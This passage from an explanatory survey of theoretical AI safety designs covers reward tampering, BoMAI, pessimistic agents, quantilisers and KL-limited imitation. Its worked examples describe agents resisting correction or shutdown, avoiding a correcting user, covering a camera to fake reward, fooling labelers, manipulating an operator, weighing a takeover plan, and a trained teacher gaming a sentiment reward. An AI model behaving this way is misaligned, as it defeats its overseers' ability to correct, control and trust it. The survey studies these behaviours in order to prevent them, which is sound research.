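The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal because a score of 1 at every step gives the largest possible total, $1/(1-\gamma)$. After that, it might care only about surviving to collect its score, which would make it hard to stop, or it might not mind being switched off. Everitt and colleagues leave open which conditions lead to which outcome.

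The ignorant agent has no incentive to change its goal, but it may do so by accident because it doesn't predict the effects of modifying itself. Agents that treat themselves as separate from the world are typically ignorant in this sense. AIXI similarly fails to account for the processor that produces its actions.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if the realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by its original goal in the situations that actually arise. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as switching to faster code, and designers don't have to penalise self-modification. Hibbard had already proved that an agent would keep its utility function if it changed itself only for a strict improvement. The newer theorem also covers an agent that breaks ties arbitrarily.

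The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each rewrite would do, and that its percepts don't depend on its code. It also shows only that the agent would preserve its goal. A realistic chess agent wouldn't send the command, but it might still alter the program that gives it the board position.

The realistic agent has a less desirable trait, which shows up in a game proposed by a commenter on Heinisch's post. An agent chooses A or B twice, and between the choices a program changes how the agent scores the result.

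| Choices | Original score | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 10 | −1 |
| A, then B | −1 | 10 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0 |
| B, then B | 1 | 1 |

An ignorant agent starts with A because it expects to choose A again. After the change it prefers B, and the result is worth −1 by its original goal. A realistic agent foresees the change, starts with B and gets 1. If it could block the program, it would get 10, so it would give up as many as 9 points to block it. This resistance is useful if the program is a virus, but the agent will resist a correction from its designers just as hard.

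Everitt and colleagues list this resistance among the realistic agent's remaining faults. They add that the agent may remove its own ability to learn new values, or its tendency to explore, if either would lower its expected score. Heinisch, who had favoured a hedonistic agent, agreed in the discussion that it might turn itself into a machine that repeats one action for ever if that gave it maximum utility.

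### Judging the future by the current reward function

The same idea works for agents that have a reward program and can run it on imagined situations. A standard reinforcement learner tries to maximise the rewards that it will actually receive, which depend on the program's future settings. In their later study of reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues have the agent score every predicted situation with the program as it is now:

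$$\text{standard: }\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_t)\qquad\qquad\text{current reward function: }\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

Here $S_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, and $\Theta_k$ stands for the program's settings at the present step $k$. Changing the settings tomorrow doesn't raise a total that the agent calculates with today's settings. They trace the principle to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for an agent that can rewrite any part of its own code. AIXI can't use the principle as it stands, because AIXI has no built-in reward program.

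The agent still has to decide how to treat possible later changes. Everitt and colleagues compare two answers in the grid of rocks and diamonds described earlier, where the program wrongly rewards rocks until the agent walks past a user who corrects the program. If the agent takes later changes into account, as the realistic agent does, it avoids the user so that the mistake stays uncorrected, and gathers rocks.

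If the agent ignores later changes to its settings, it plans as though its current settings will guide all its later actions. It has no reason to avoid the user or change the settings, so it walks past the user, receives the correction and gathers diamonds. Ignoring later changes was a defect in 2016, but here it keeps the agent open to correction.

This openness has drawbacks. The agent won't protect its reward program from accidents, and it may push rocks into the goal area only to push them out again after a correction. It also has no reason to seek the user out, so in a grid where its route to the rocks didn't pass the user, it would go on gathering rocks.

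The result needs two more assumptions. The reward program must score only the state of the world, and it must affect the world only through the agent's actions. The second assumption fails if people or other machines can read the program, because the agent may then want to change the program to persuade them that the agent will cooperate. Faked inputs need a separate remedy. Everitt and colleagues follow Hibbard's proposal and apply the reward program to the agent's beliefs.

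### Learning a utility function from rewards

Designers who can't write down what they value might have the agent learn it. Daniel Dewey proposed a value learner, which gives each utility function in a pool of possible ones a probability based on the evidence, then maximises expected utility over the pool. Everitt and Hutter study a version called value reinforcement learning, in which the evidence is a reward. A person sees the state $s$ and reports the state's true utility, and the agent receives a reward $r$, which may differ from that utility if somebody has altered the sensor.

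Treating the reward as evidence about the utility function does not by itself change the agent's behaviour. When the agent receives $r$ in state $s$, it rules out every candidate utility function that does not assign $r$ to $s$, so its expected utility is exactly $r$. Everitt and Hutter prove that this agent values every action just as an ordinary reward maximiser does.

They illustrate the failure with chess. The agent can reach a neutral position or lose. It gives probability 2/3 to a utility function that scores a loss at −1 and 1/3 to one that scores a loss at 1. Both score the neutral position at 0.

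| Action | Value without the constraint | Value if the agent can't choose its evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the neutral position, sensor intact | 0 | 0 |
| Lose, sensor intact | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Lose, with the sensor fixed at 1 | 1 | Not allowed |

The agent prefers the last action. It would treat a reward of 1 after a loss as proof that losing is good, and it can make sure that it receives that reward.

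Everitt and Hutter therefore restrict what the agent may do. It has two ways to predict a reward. $B(r\mid s)$ is the probability that its sensor will report $r$ in state $s$, while $C(r\mid s)$ is the probability that $r$ is the true utility of $s$, according to its candidate functions. It may take an action only if

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$$

for every reward $r$ and every state $s$ that the action might lead to. If the agent loses with an intact sensor, both probabilities of a reward of 1 are 1/3, so the action passes. If it has fixed the sensor at 1, $B$ is 1 and $C$ is still 1/3, so the action fails. Designers don't have to list the forbidden acts or find the sensor in the agent's model.

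Under this constraint, the agent can't expect an action to shift its beliefs about the true utility function in a particular direction. It can still learn, because the reward it receives can change those beliefs. Everitt and Hutter prove that the value of a permitted action equals its expected utility under the agent's present beliefs, which removes the incentive to choose convenient evidence. The rule still allows some broken sensors. In the neutral position, a sensor stuck at 0 is permitted because both candidates predict 0 anyway, but the agent gains nothing by breaking it.

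They also ran a small simulation with 20 states, each combining one of five conditions of the world with one of four conditions of the sensor. The sensor could be intact, reverse the sign of the reward, or be stuck at −3 or at 3. There were ten candidate utility functions. The ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The constrained agent could choose only permitted actions, which under most settings led only to states with an intact sensor.

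The programmers gave the constrained agent a good deal of help. It inferred its initial beliefs about utility from two states in which they guaranteed that the sensor was intact. It also took only one action and received one reward, so it never had to make a long plan. The theory itself assumes that at least one permitted action exists, and that the sensor fails only if the agent deliberately interferes with it. The equality must also hold exactly, which a learned model would rarely achieve. Designers would need to allow some tolerance, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how much they could allow before the result no longer held.

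The pool of candidate utility functions may include one that scores a state by whatever reward the agent receives there. This is the proximal hypothesis in the form of a utility function. Every reward fits it, whether or not the sensor is intact, so no amount of data will let the agent rule it out. Everitt and Hutter hope that it will have too little prior weight to matter, or that designers can restrict the pool to functions that ignore the sensor. Both remedies depend on the designers' choice of pool and prior.

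### Assistance games

A person's behaviour contains much more evidence about what they want than a single number does. In an assistance game, a person and an AI assistant share one reward function, but only the person knows it. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) traces the idea to earlier models with hidden goals and to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016. *AssistanceZero* presents these games as an alternative way to train AI assistants, because they account for the assistant's uncertainty about what its user wants.

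Uncertainty gives the assistant a reason to ask. Suppose the cleaning robot finds papers on the floor and thinks there is a 70 per cent chance they are rubbish. Throwing away rubbish gains the owner 1 unit of utility, throwing away notes loses 3, and asking a question loses 0.1 because it takes time.

| Action | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Throw the papers away | 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 |
| Leave them | 0 |
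| Ask, then do as the owner says | 0.7 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.6 |

The robot asks. If the owner reaches for the off switch as the robot picks up the papers, it should usually let her stop it, because her reaction is evidence that the papers are notes.

This deference weakens when the robot knows more than the owner. Suppose it has read the papers and is 95 per cent sure that they are rubbish, while the owner reaches for the switch whenever it touches any paper. It therefore learns nothing new from her reaction. Carrying on is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.8 and stopping is worth 0, so the robot has a reason to avoid being switched off, for her sake. An assistant may also have reasons to affect what the person can see. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* uses an experimental model to study the trade-offs.

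Everitt and colleagues analyse agents that learn the intended reward function directly from what people do. Under assumptions like those above, such an agent's only reason to influence this evidence is to make it more informative. That is better than wanting to falsify it, but the agent might get more information by interrogating someone against their will. They also describe an agent that works out what reward function people would have given it if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy, and then pursues that reward function. Pressuring people would gain this agent nothing, except perhaps better information about that hypothetical case.

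Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent with a learned goal will face a "fundamental ambiguity in the data about its goal", and they extend this concern to goals learned from human behaviour. That behaviour also reaches the agent through cameras, cables and memory. If a robot's owner presses a button whenever the floor is clean, she might value the clean floor or the press itself, and the robot might value the record of the press in its memory.

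An assistance game provides some evidence against the second possibility, because the robot assumes that the owner acts to get what she wants. If she wanted the button pressed for its own sake, she would press it nearly all the time. Suppose such a person would leave it alone only one time in ten. After ten independent occasions when the floor is dirty and she doesn't press it, the odds of this hypothesis relative to one that predicted no press have fallen by a factor of ten billion. A bare reward signal doesn't provide this evidence, because it comes with no assumption about why anybody sends it.

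The third possibility is harder to exclude, because the robot has to identify which events in the world are the owner's actions. If its designers define her actions as entries in a log, a forged entry counts as something she did. The designers have to define them instead as movements of a particular person, in terms that the robot's model of the world can use.

In 2026 a critic raised a more basic objection. The critic argued that designers send a reward as a message about the behaviour they want, but the problem AIXI solves treats it only as a number to maximise, so a perfect solution unsurprisingly ignores what the designers meant. On this view, advanced AI has to solve a problem much closer to an assistance game. AIXI doesn't solve such a game, so how it would rank hypotheses about rewards is a poor guide to how a good assistant would rank hypotheses about values. The critic adds that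 people also know they perceive the world through their own physical senses, yet they still learn what others want. The critic also finds it odd to imagine people sending only the crudest signals to an agent with unlimited learning ability.

The objection is right about AIXI, and it limits what AIXI's behaviour can show about an agent that treats reward as evidence of something else. But such an agent would still not be easy to build. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn from data how people's behaviour relates to it. The designers have to specify that relationship. A rule that assumes people act more or less rationally also fails if the agent has tampered with the record of what they did. People learn one another's values, but they start with similar bodies and needs, and an artificial agent's prior would have to make up for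 not sharing them.

### Asking for a clean floor

A clean office floor is about as simple as a real goal can be, but each of the designs above still needs somebody to specify it.

| Design | What the designers must supply |
|---|---|
| Utility-based AIXI | A score for every possible record of images and commands |
| Model-based utility | A description that will pick out dirt in a model the agent hasn't learned yet |
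| Current reward function | A program that correctly scores any situation the agent can imagine |
| Value reinforcement learning | A pool of candidate goals that includes the right one, with prior odds |
| Assistance game | Candidate goals, and a rule that connects them with a person's behaviour |

Suppose the designers choose a model-based utility and use a thousand labelled photographs to show the robot what a clean floor is. The robot looks for something in its model that matches the labels. Several things might match equally well in ordinary conditions and differ only in unusual ones.

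| What the robot's model tracks | Tidy office | Dirt under a rug | Dirty floor, photograph over the lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt on the floor | Clean | Dirty | Dirty |
| Dirt visible from the ceiling | Clean | Clean | Dirty |
| Dirt in the camera image | Clean | Clean | Clean |
| The label that the designers would give | Clean | Dirty, if they look | Dirty, if they notice |

If every photograph shows either a tidy office or a plainly dirty one, the photographs can't distinguish between the four rows. The designers could rule out the second and third rows by adding examples with rugs and covered lenses, which they could label correctly because they had set up the scenes themselves. The last row would still fit every example, since the designers supplied all the labels, and a robot that adopted it could score well by fooling the designers. Only a preference built into the matching algorithm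 could favour the first row over the last.

The reward program may also stop matching the agent's model when the model is updated. Everitt and colleagues describe a model that represents 90 per cent confidence in one state as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and an updated model that represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward program that reads the first number would then reward the opposite of what it rewarded before, although nothing in the world had changed. An agent that foresees this may try to preserve its old model, including any errors in it. An agent that ignores such changes won't resist the update, but someone then has to adjust the reward program to fit the new model.

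Matching is even harder for AIXI, because it uses a mixture of infinitely many programs instead of one model. One program may track objects, another may track particles, and a third may contain nothing that corresponds to a floor. Hibbard avoids this problem by having his agent choose the most probable model. Utility-based AIXI avoids it by scoring histories, which all the programs share, but the designers then have to define a clean floor in terms of images and commands.

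Even if something in the robot's model perfectly matched what the designers meant by dirt, maximising cleanliness could still cause problems. Suppose the robot's goal really is to keep dirt off the floor, and it never touches its camera except to keep the lens clear. It can keep the floor clean 95 per cent of the time with people coming and going, and 99.9 per cent if it locks them out, so it locks the door. The designers could add a term for people's access to the office, but they would then need something in the robot's model that matched "people" and "free to enter", and they would have to decide how much dirt an hour of access was worth.

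## Designs that limit the agent: short horizons, pessimism and imitation

Designers might be able to stop the robot from locking the office door without correcting its goal. They could make it indifferent to everything after the end of a short session, have it avoid plans that might go badly, or limit it to things a human cleaner might do. All three changes can keep AIXI's very broad class of possible worlds, but each makes the robot somewhat less capable.

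### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. Each episode has a fixed number of steps. At each step, the agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator tries to open the door early, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step gives a reward of 0. The agent maximises only its reward in the current episode.

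BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, and the episode's rewards are final by the time she leaves. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and honest answers earn 0.8 per step. At step 40, the agent sees a way to persuade the operator to leave and start a takeover for it. The plan has a 90 per cent chance of success, and success would earn 1 per step from then on.

| Rewards the agent counts | Keep answering honestly | Send the operator out at step 40 |
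|---|---|---|
| This episode | 80 | 32 |
| The next million steps | 800,000 | About 900,000 |

BoMAI would keep answering even if the takeover were certain to succeed. AIXI with a long horizon would send the operator out.

A short horizon would not be enough without the sealed room. An agent that counts only the reward from the next 100 steps could still tape a photograph over a camera at the first step and collect the maximum reward for the other 99. In the sealed room, the reward comes from a person whom the agent can influence only with text.

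The agent also needs a safe way to learn, since exploration can lead it into traps. A second person, the mentor, therefore sometimes chooses the actions for a whole episode. The probability of this is proportional to how much the agent expects to learn from it, up to a maximum of 1. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter prove that this probability falls to zero over time and that the agent's reward per episode eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

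### Why the prior has to favour a frozen world

BoMAI has to learn that outside events can't affect its reward, but it may not have enough evidence to establish this. Believing that its reward is the number the operator types would be harmless. If it instead believed that its reward is the number in a certain memory cell, it would have a reason to trick the operator into starting a process that changes the cell after she leaves.

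AIXI averages over all its hypotheses, but BoMAI plans each episode with the single most probable one. Its designers therefore need the harmless hypothesis to have more weight than harmful ones, and they do this by limiting memory. Each program in the agent's prior has unlimited memory between episodes but only $\ell$ cells of working memory during one. The program's weight is proportional to $c^{\ell}$, where $0 < c < 1$, and also depends on the rest of the program.

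A program that treats the outside world as frozen during an episode only has to track the room while the episode lasts. It can work out what happened outside afterwards, with unlimited memory. A program in which outside events affect the episode's rewards has to track those events during the episode as well, which should take more memory.

Suppose the harmful program uses 50 more cells than the harmless one. If $c$ is 1/2, its weight falls by a factor of $2^{50}$. It could still outweigh the harmless program if it were simpler in other ways, for example if its rules gave it a $2^{60}$ advantage. If $c$ is 1/10, its weight falls by a factor of $10^{50}$, and the harmless program easily outweighs it even with that advantage.

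The safety theorem's two main assumptions are that the prior includes the true environment and that every sufficiently accurate harmful model uses more working memory than the true one. Under these assumptions, Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of the agent using only harmless models from some episode onwards approaches 1 as $c$ approaches 0.

The assumption about memory is plausible but unproved. The evidence reported for it is that, among programs scoring above the median on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. This evidence is weak because the two kinds of program that matter here model the same room and differ only in how they treat the world outside.

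The memory penalty also slows learning. If an accurate model of the room needs 100 more cells than a crude one, at $c = 1/10$ the accurate model starts out $10^{100}$ times less probable and needs about 332 bits of evidence to become equally probable.

### Convincing answers and early episodes

The theorem doesn't cover the episodes before the agent settles on harmless models. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn very early that opening the door ends its reward, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This argument is reasonable but informal. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, an online discussion of an earlier draft, a critic pointed out that results of this kind assume nothing goes irreversibly wrong before they apply.

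Even with a harmless model, the agent has a reason to manipulate its operator, because it earns reward for answers that convince her, whether or not they are correct. One commenter imagined asking the agent whether some symptoms need emergency treatment. If the right answer is yes, the agent would say no, because the episode would end if the patient left for hospital.

Cohen answered that people could test the agent's suggestions outside the room and come back better informed. For instance, a cancer researcher could try a proposed treatment, then ask in a later episode why the next proposal might fail. The commenter replied that the agent would also design each criticism to convince, so people might have to search an enormous tree of arguments and counterarguments.

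Another worry in the discussion was that the agent might persuade the operator of harmful ideas, which she would then spread. Cohen thought such a catastrophe unlikely because the agent would not be aiming to affect the outside world. That lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, since a very persuasive agent could change what its operator does for the rest of her life.

The agent could also threaten to damage the outside world unless the operator gave it the maximum reward. Cohen and colleagues consider such threats weak, because the agent can act on the outside world only through the operator, and she can refuse to do anything for it.

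BoMAI's main limitation is that it can do only tasks whose results somebody can judge before leaving the room. It can propose an experiment but can't run one and learn from the outcome within the same episode. In the online discussion, Paul Christiano said that people who relied on such an agent would soon fall behind others with less restricted AI advisers. Like AIXI, the fully defined agent would also require far too much computation to run.

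Developers can also use a short horizon without the room. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes myopic training, in which developers never adjust a model in response to outcomes beyond a set time limit. It cites work by Farquhar and colleagues, who combined myopic training with an overseer's approval and avoided multi-step reward hacking in language-model agents, including on a programming task. But a short horizon alone does not prevent exploits that pay off within the time limit, such as the photograph over the lens.

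### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, by Cohen and Hutter, keeps a long horizon and changes how the agent handles doubt. The agent ranks its world models by their share of belief and takes them from the top until their combined share exceeds a number $\beta$, such as 0.95. It ignores the rest and chooses the policy whose worst result among the selected models is best:

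$$\pi^{\beta}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^{\beta}}V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

Here $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}$ is the set of selected models and $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in model $\nu$.

Suppose the cleaning robot has three world models and can either clean as usual, try a new floor polish, or tape a photograph over its lens. The table shows the long-run reward per step that each model predicts for each action.

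| World model | Share of belief | Clean as usual | Try the polish | Tape up the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The camera image determines the reward | 0.80 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 |
| The supervisors' satisfaction determines the reward | 0.17 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Doing anything new ends all reward | 0.03 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

An agent that chose by the average would tape up the photograph. The pessimistic agent's choice depends on $\beta$.

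| $\beta$ | Models it considers | Worst case for usual cleaning | Worst case for the polish | Worst case for the photograph | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | First | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 | Photograph |
| 0.90 | First and second | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 | Polish |
| 0.98 | All three | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | Usual cleaning |

Pessimism also removes the motive to test where reward comes from. At $\beta = 0.90$, the robot could put the photograph up for one step, then take it down if the reward fell. An ordinary agent would risk that small loss for the chance of a large gain. The pessimistic robot judges the test by the second model, in which the test only loses reward, so it goes straight to the polish. It therefore violates the second assumption in Cohen's argument for tampering, that an advanced agent acts rationally on the benefits and drawbacks of learning.

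A cautious agent would learn little by itself, so this design also has a mentor. At each step, the agent draws one world model and one guess about the mentor's policy at random, according to its beliefs, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get in that world. The agent lets the mentor choose the next action if this amount exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case reward is 0.

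At $\beta = 0.98$, the robot's worst case is 0.7. Suppose it draws the second model and a mentor who would use the polish, which gives 0.8. If the margin is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, the robot has a 5 per cent chance of handing over to the mentor. If the mentor then uses the polish and the reward continues, this refutes the third model, and the robot can use the polish itself. A similar model, in which anything new except polish ends all reward, would not be refuted and would still deter the robot from taping up the photograph.

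A mentor could also help the dogmatic robot described earlier, which believed that leaving the corridor would end all reward. The mentor's choice to enter an office goes into the history as the robot's own action, so an ordinary reward there would refute the belief.

### A guarantee about events that have never happened

Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem covers any event $E$ that a program could recognise from the history within set limits on time and memory, so designers don't have to list every disaster in advance. For each such event, the agent's models include one that matches the true world until $E$ happens and then gives a reward of 0 for ever. Until $E$ happens, this model predicts as well as the true one, so evidence can't reduce its weight relative to the true model's. If $\beta$ is high enough to include this model, causing $E$ has a worst-case value of 0, and the agent does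 something else or asks its mentor.

If $w_E$ is the twin's prior weight, the probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

The theorem assumes that the agent's class of models includes the true world. It also assumes that the actual reward always stays above some positive minimum, so the agent never receives the reward of 0 that it tries to avoid.

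A useful guarantee can require extreme pessimism. Suppose that after a long period under the mentor's control, the agent gives the true model a weight of one half, and the twin's program is ten bits longer than the true model's. The twin then has a weight of about 0.0005, and a 99 per cent guarantee requires a $\beta$ of about 0.999995. If $E$ takes 100 bits to describe, $1-\beta$ has to be about $4\times10^{-33}$.

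At that setting, the agent also considers models in which harmless new acts end all reward. A model in which the first use of a new polish ends all reward may be as simple as one in which the first fire does. The agent can't tell which new acts people would object to, so the mentor may have to try each one first.

The theorem protects only against unprecedented events. If the mentor once covers the lens to clean it, a covered lens is no longer unprecedented. The theorem could still rule out a narrower event, such as covering the lens with a photograph, but this event takes more bits to describe and so requires a higher $\beta$.

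Cohen and Hutter's own example shows a less obvious gap in the guarantee. A mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, earning 1 for heads and 0.5 for tails, an average of 0.75. They prove that the agent will choose heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever the value of $\beta$, and that an observer will eventually become 99 per cent certain that the choices are biased. The observer's reaching that certainty is also an unprecedented event. With $\beta$ close to 1, the agent almost never takes the step that first causes such an event, so the flip that finally convinces the observer must usually be the mentor's. The guarantee therefore covers the last step before an event but not the actions that prepare for it, and a trustworthy mentor could set off a disaster without realising how close the agent had already brought it.

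The coin example also shows that a pessimistic agent can outperform its mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that its chance of asking for help falls to zero. They expect a 99 per cent pessimistic agent to do better than a person in practice, because people often miss patterns that their own observations make 99 per cent certain. They have not proved this for complex worlds, and they have no practical algorithm for a powerful version of the agent. They also describe their argument that pessimism prevents wireheading as informal, and ask for more rigour before anyone relies on it.

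### Choosing from the better part of a trusted distribution

A quantiliser directly limits the search for the best action. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the design, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The designers start with a trusted distribution over actions, such as how often people would choose each one. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of the distribution, such as the best 10 per cent when $q = 0.1$. If several actions tie at the cut-off, the version in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) shares the remaining probability among them in proportion to the trusted distribution.

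If people choose action $a$ with probability $D(a)$, a quantiliser chooses it with probability at most $D(a)/q$, so its expected damage is at most $1/q$ times theirs.

In the next example, one in 10,000 of the plans people would choose involves tampering with the camera, which causes 100 units of damage. No other plan does any damage. The reward program doesn't count the damage and gives tampering the highest score.

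| $q$ | Chance of tampering, at most | Average reward from the program | Greatest expected damage | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure imitation) | 1 in 10,000 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 0.95 | 1.00 | −0.05 |

A maximiser would tamper every time. *Embedded Agency* compares a quantiliser to someone who picks at random from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. The person will probably get a good apple without inspecting any.

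The best guarantee in the table comes from an intermediate $q$. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's result that no other strategy has a better guarantee when the reward program can only overestimate performance by an unlimited amount. If it can underestimate performance without limit, either pure imitation or pure maximisation has the better guarantee. If it can err without limit in both directions, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

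Carey also trained quantilisers on recordings of people doing three simulated tasks with faulty rewards. Maximisers gamed the reward in all three, for example by making a simulated walker lean forward until it fell over. The quantilisers did better than the maximisers on every task, but they clearly beat plain imitation only on the walking task, at $q = 0.01$. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task with a theoretical guarantee. The quantilisers learned from a limited number of recordings and copied them imperfectly, so they only approximated the agent in the theorem.

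Repeated decisions weaken the bound. An agent that picks from the best 10 per cent of actions at each of 20 steps can make a particular sequence of actions up to $10^{20}$ times as likely as a person would. Quantilising once over complete plans keeps the factor at 10, but the agent then needs a trusted distribution over whole plans. MIRI lists repeated games among quantilisation's known weaknesses.

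A quantiliser loses some capability because it rarely finds strategies that people would almost never try, even harmless and very good ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* rejects general limits on the amount of optimisation for this reason, arguing that they are unlikely to be worth the lost performance.

### Why staying close to an imitator may fail

Developers of language models have long used a related safeguard. They train a base model to predict human text, then improve it with reinforcement learning while penalising it for moving too far from the base model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

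$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,b)=\sum_a\pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{b(a)}$$

Here, $\pi$ is the trained policy and $b$ is the base policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A policy that always does something the base policy does one time in 100 has a divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats. If the base policy never does it, the divergence is infinite. A quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ also stays within 4.6 nats of its trusted distribution.

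Keeping the agent close to a base policy protects against anything the base policy would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show why this protection can fail if the base policy is only a learned imitation of people. The training data can't settle what people would do in a new situation, so a well-calibrated imitation has to give some probability to acts that people would never choose. A reward maximiser can seek those acts out.

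Their proof uses a twin much like the one in the theorem about pessimism. For every model of human behaviour, another model predicts the same actions until some unprecedented event $E$, and from then on predicts actions that earn nearly the maximum reward. No data from before $E$ can tell the two apart. The second model needs only a longer program, so a Solomonoff-style imitator always gives it some weight. The divergence, measured in bits, is then at most about

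$$K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi)+d$$

Here $K(U)$ and $K(E)$ are the complexities of the utility function and the event. The third term is the complexity of the value $v$ that the agent aims for, multiplied by the probability that the imitator assigned to the history. The constant $d$ covers the code for planning. The bound doesn't depend on how long the agent acts after the switch.

An agent with a budget of 10 nats could behave like a person until the first fire drill and maximise reward from then on, if the code for doing so took only 14 bits (about 9.7 nats). Real planning code would take more, but a budget set per word or per action adds up. At 0.01 nats per action, the total reaches 1,000 nats after 100,000 actions.

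More training data would help very little. It makes the imitator more accurate in familiar situations, but simple new events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this to the trouble self-driving car developers have with road conditions missing from even enormous datasets.

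The theorem shows that a harmful policy can stay within the budget, but not that training will find one. The result matters only if getting nearly maximum reward requires harmful behaviour, a claim Cohen and colleagues take from the earlier argument about tampering.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment in 2024 with Mixtral, an open-weight language model then close to the state of the art. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, while Mixtral played the student. A separate program rewarded the teacher for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The base policy was the unmodified Mixtral, and the teacher had a fixed budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

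The teachers tended towards silence. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and a silent teacher tended to get silent replies. The teacher used much of its budget early on to establish this pattern. The base model then predicted silence too, so continuing used very little more of the budget. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more exchanges. With 10 nats, it was only partly silent.

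With a budget of 10 nats, a policy can reliably do something the base model does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence, so the agent's behaviour probably differed more from a human's than from the base model's. In longer conversations with the same budget, silence was about as common as before at 10 nats and more common at 20. Another language model, comparing transcripts, preferred the base model's teacher to the 20-nat one 89 per cent of the time and to the 10-nat one 85 per cent of the time.

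The experiment supports the claim that a maximiser can steer an imitator into simple behaviour for a small, mostly one-off penalty. It doesn't test whether an agent would wait for an unprecedented event and then seek power, and Cohen and colleagues say their systems were too weak for that. Silence is also simple anyway, so the result doesn't confirm that policies are simple because they maximise reward. Cohen and colleagues did only seven training runs, and discarded one because the agent had learned too little.

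### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which considers several plausible models of the person it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Weighted average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.630 | 0.50 |
| Mop | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.368 | 0.30 |
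| Cover the lens | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator, averaging with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, gives covering the lens a probability of 0.002. An agent that is certain to cover the lens diverges from this imitator by 6.2 nats, which is well within a limit of 10 nats. The pessimistic imitator gives covering the lens a probability of 0, so no finite limit would allow it. Its probabilities sum to only 0.8, and it asks a person for help the remaining 20% of the time.

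If the set of models considered includes the true model of the person, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. Any policy that stays within a given limit on divergence from the imitator then stays within the same limit for the actual person. Cohen and colleagues cite proofs that the true model stays in the set with high probability if the threshold for inclusion is low enough, and that the imitator asks for help less and less often.

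This protects only against things the person would never do. It also rules out some useful acts that no person would think of, and Cohen and colleagues expect "decently-superhuman" performance at best. They also have no practical way to build the imitator. They suggest approximating it with an ensemble, a group of separately trained models. Where a catastrophe is possible, they would not recommend this without a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility.

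### From AIXI variants to language models

AIXI Labs, a safety organisation launched in 2026 whose researchers include Cole Wyeth, aims to apply designs like these to agents built on language models. Its main inspiration for safer agents is Cohen's conservative variants of AIXI. It plans to study the safety of each variant in theory, build practical versions and try to make them fail. It hopes developers of leading AI systems will adopt whatever works. It doesn't intend to train language models to be more like AIXI, and says it would, if anything, advise against it.

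The organisation is doubtful about how much of this will succeed. It thinks practical versions are plausible only if very advanced AI arrives somewhat later than it might and alignment turns out to be fairly easy. It also thinks the science of deep learning is still too weak to predict with confidence how a method will carry over. Wyeth had already acknowledged in *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* that moving from this theory to efficient, or even finite, systems often takes a lot of work.

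Cohen's proof assumes that at least one of the plausible models is right about the person in every new situation. If the ensemble consists of language models trained on much the same text, they may all make the same mistake about a situation missing from that text. They would then agree, and the agent would go ahead without asking for help.

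## Whether trained AI systems resemble the ideal agent

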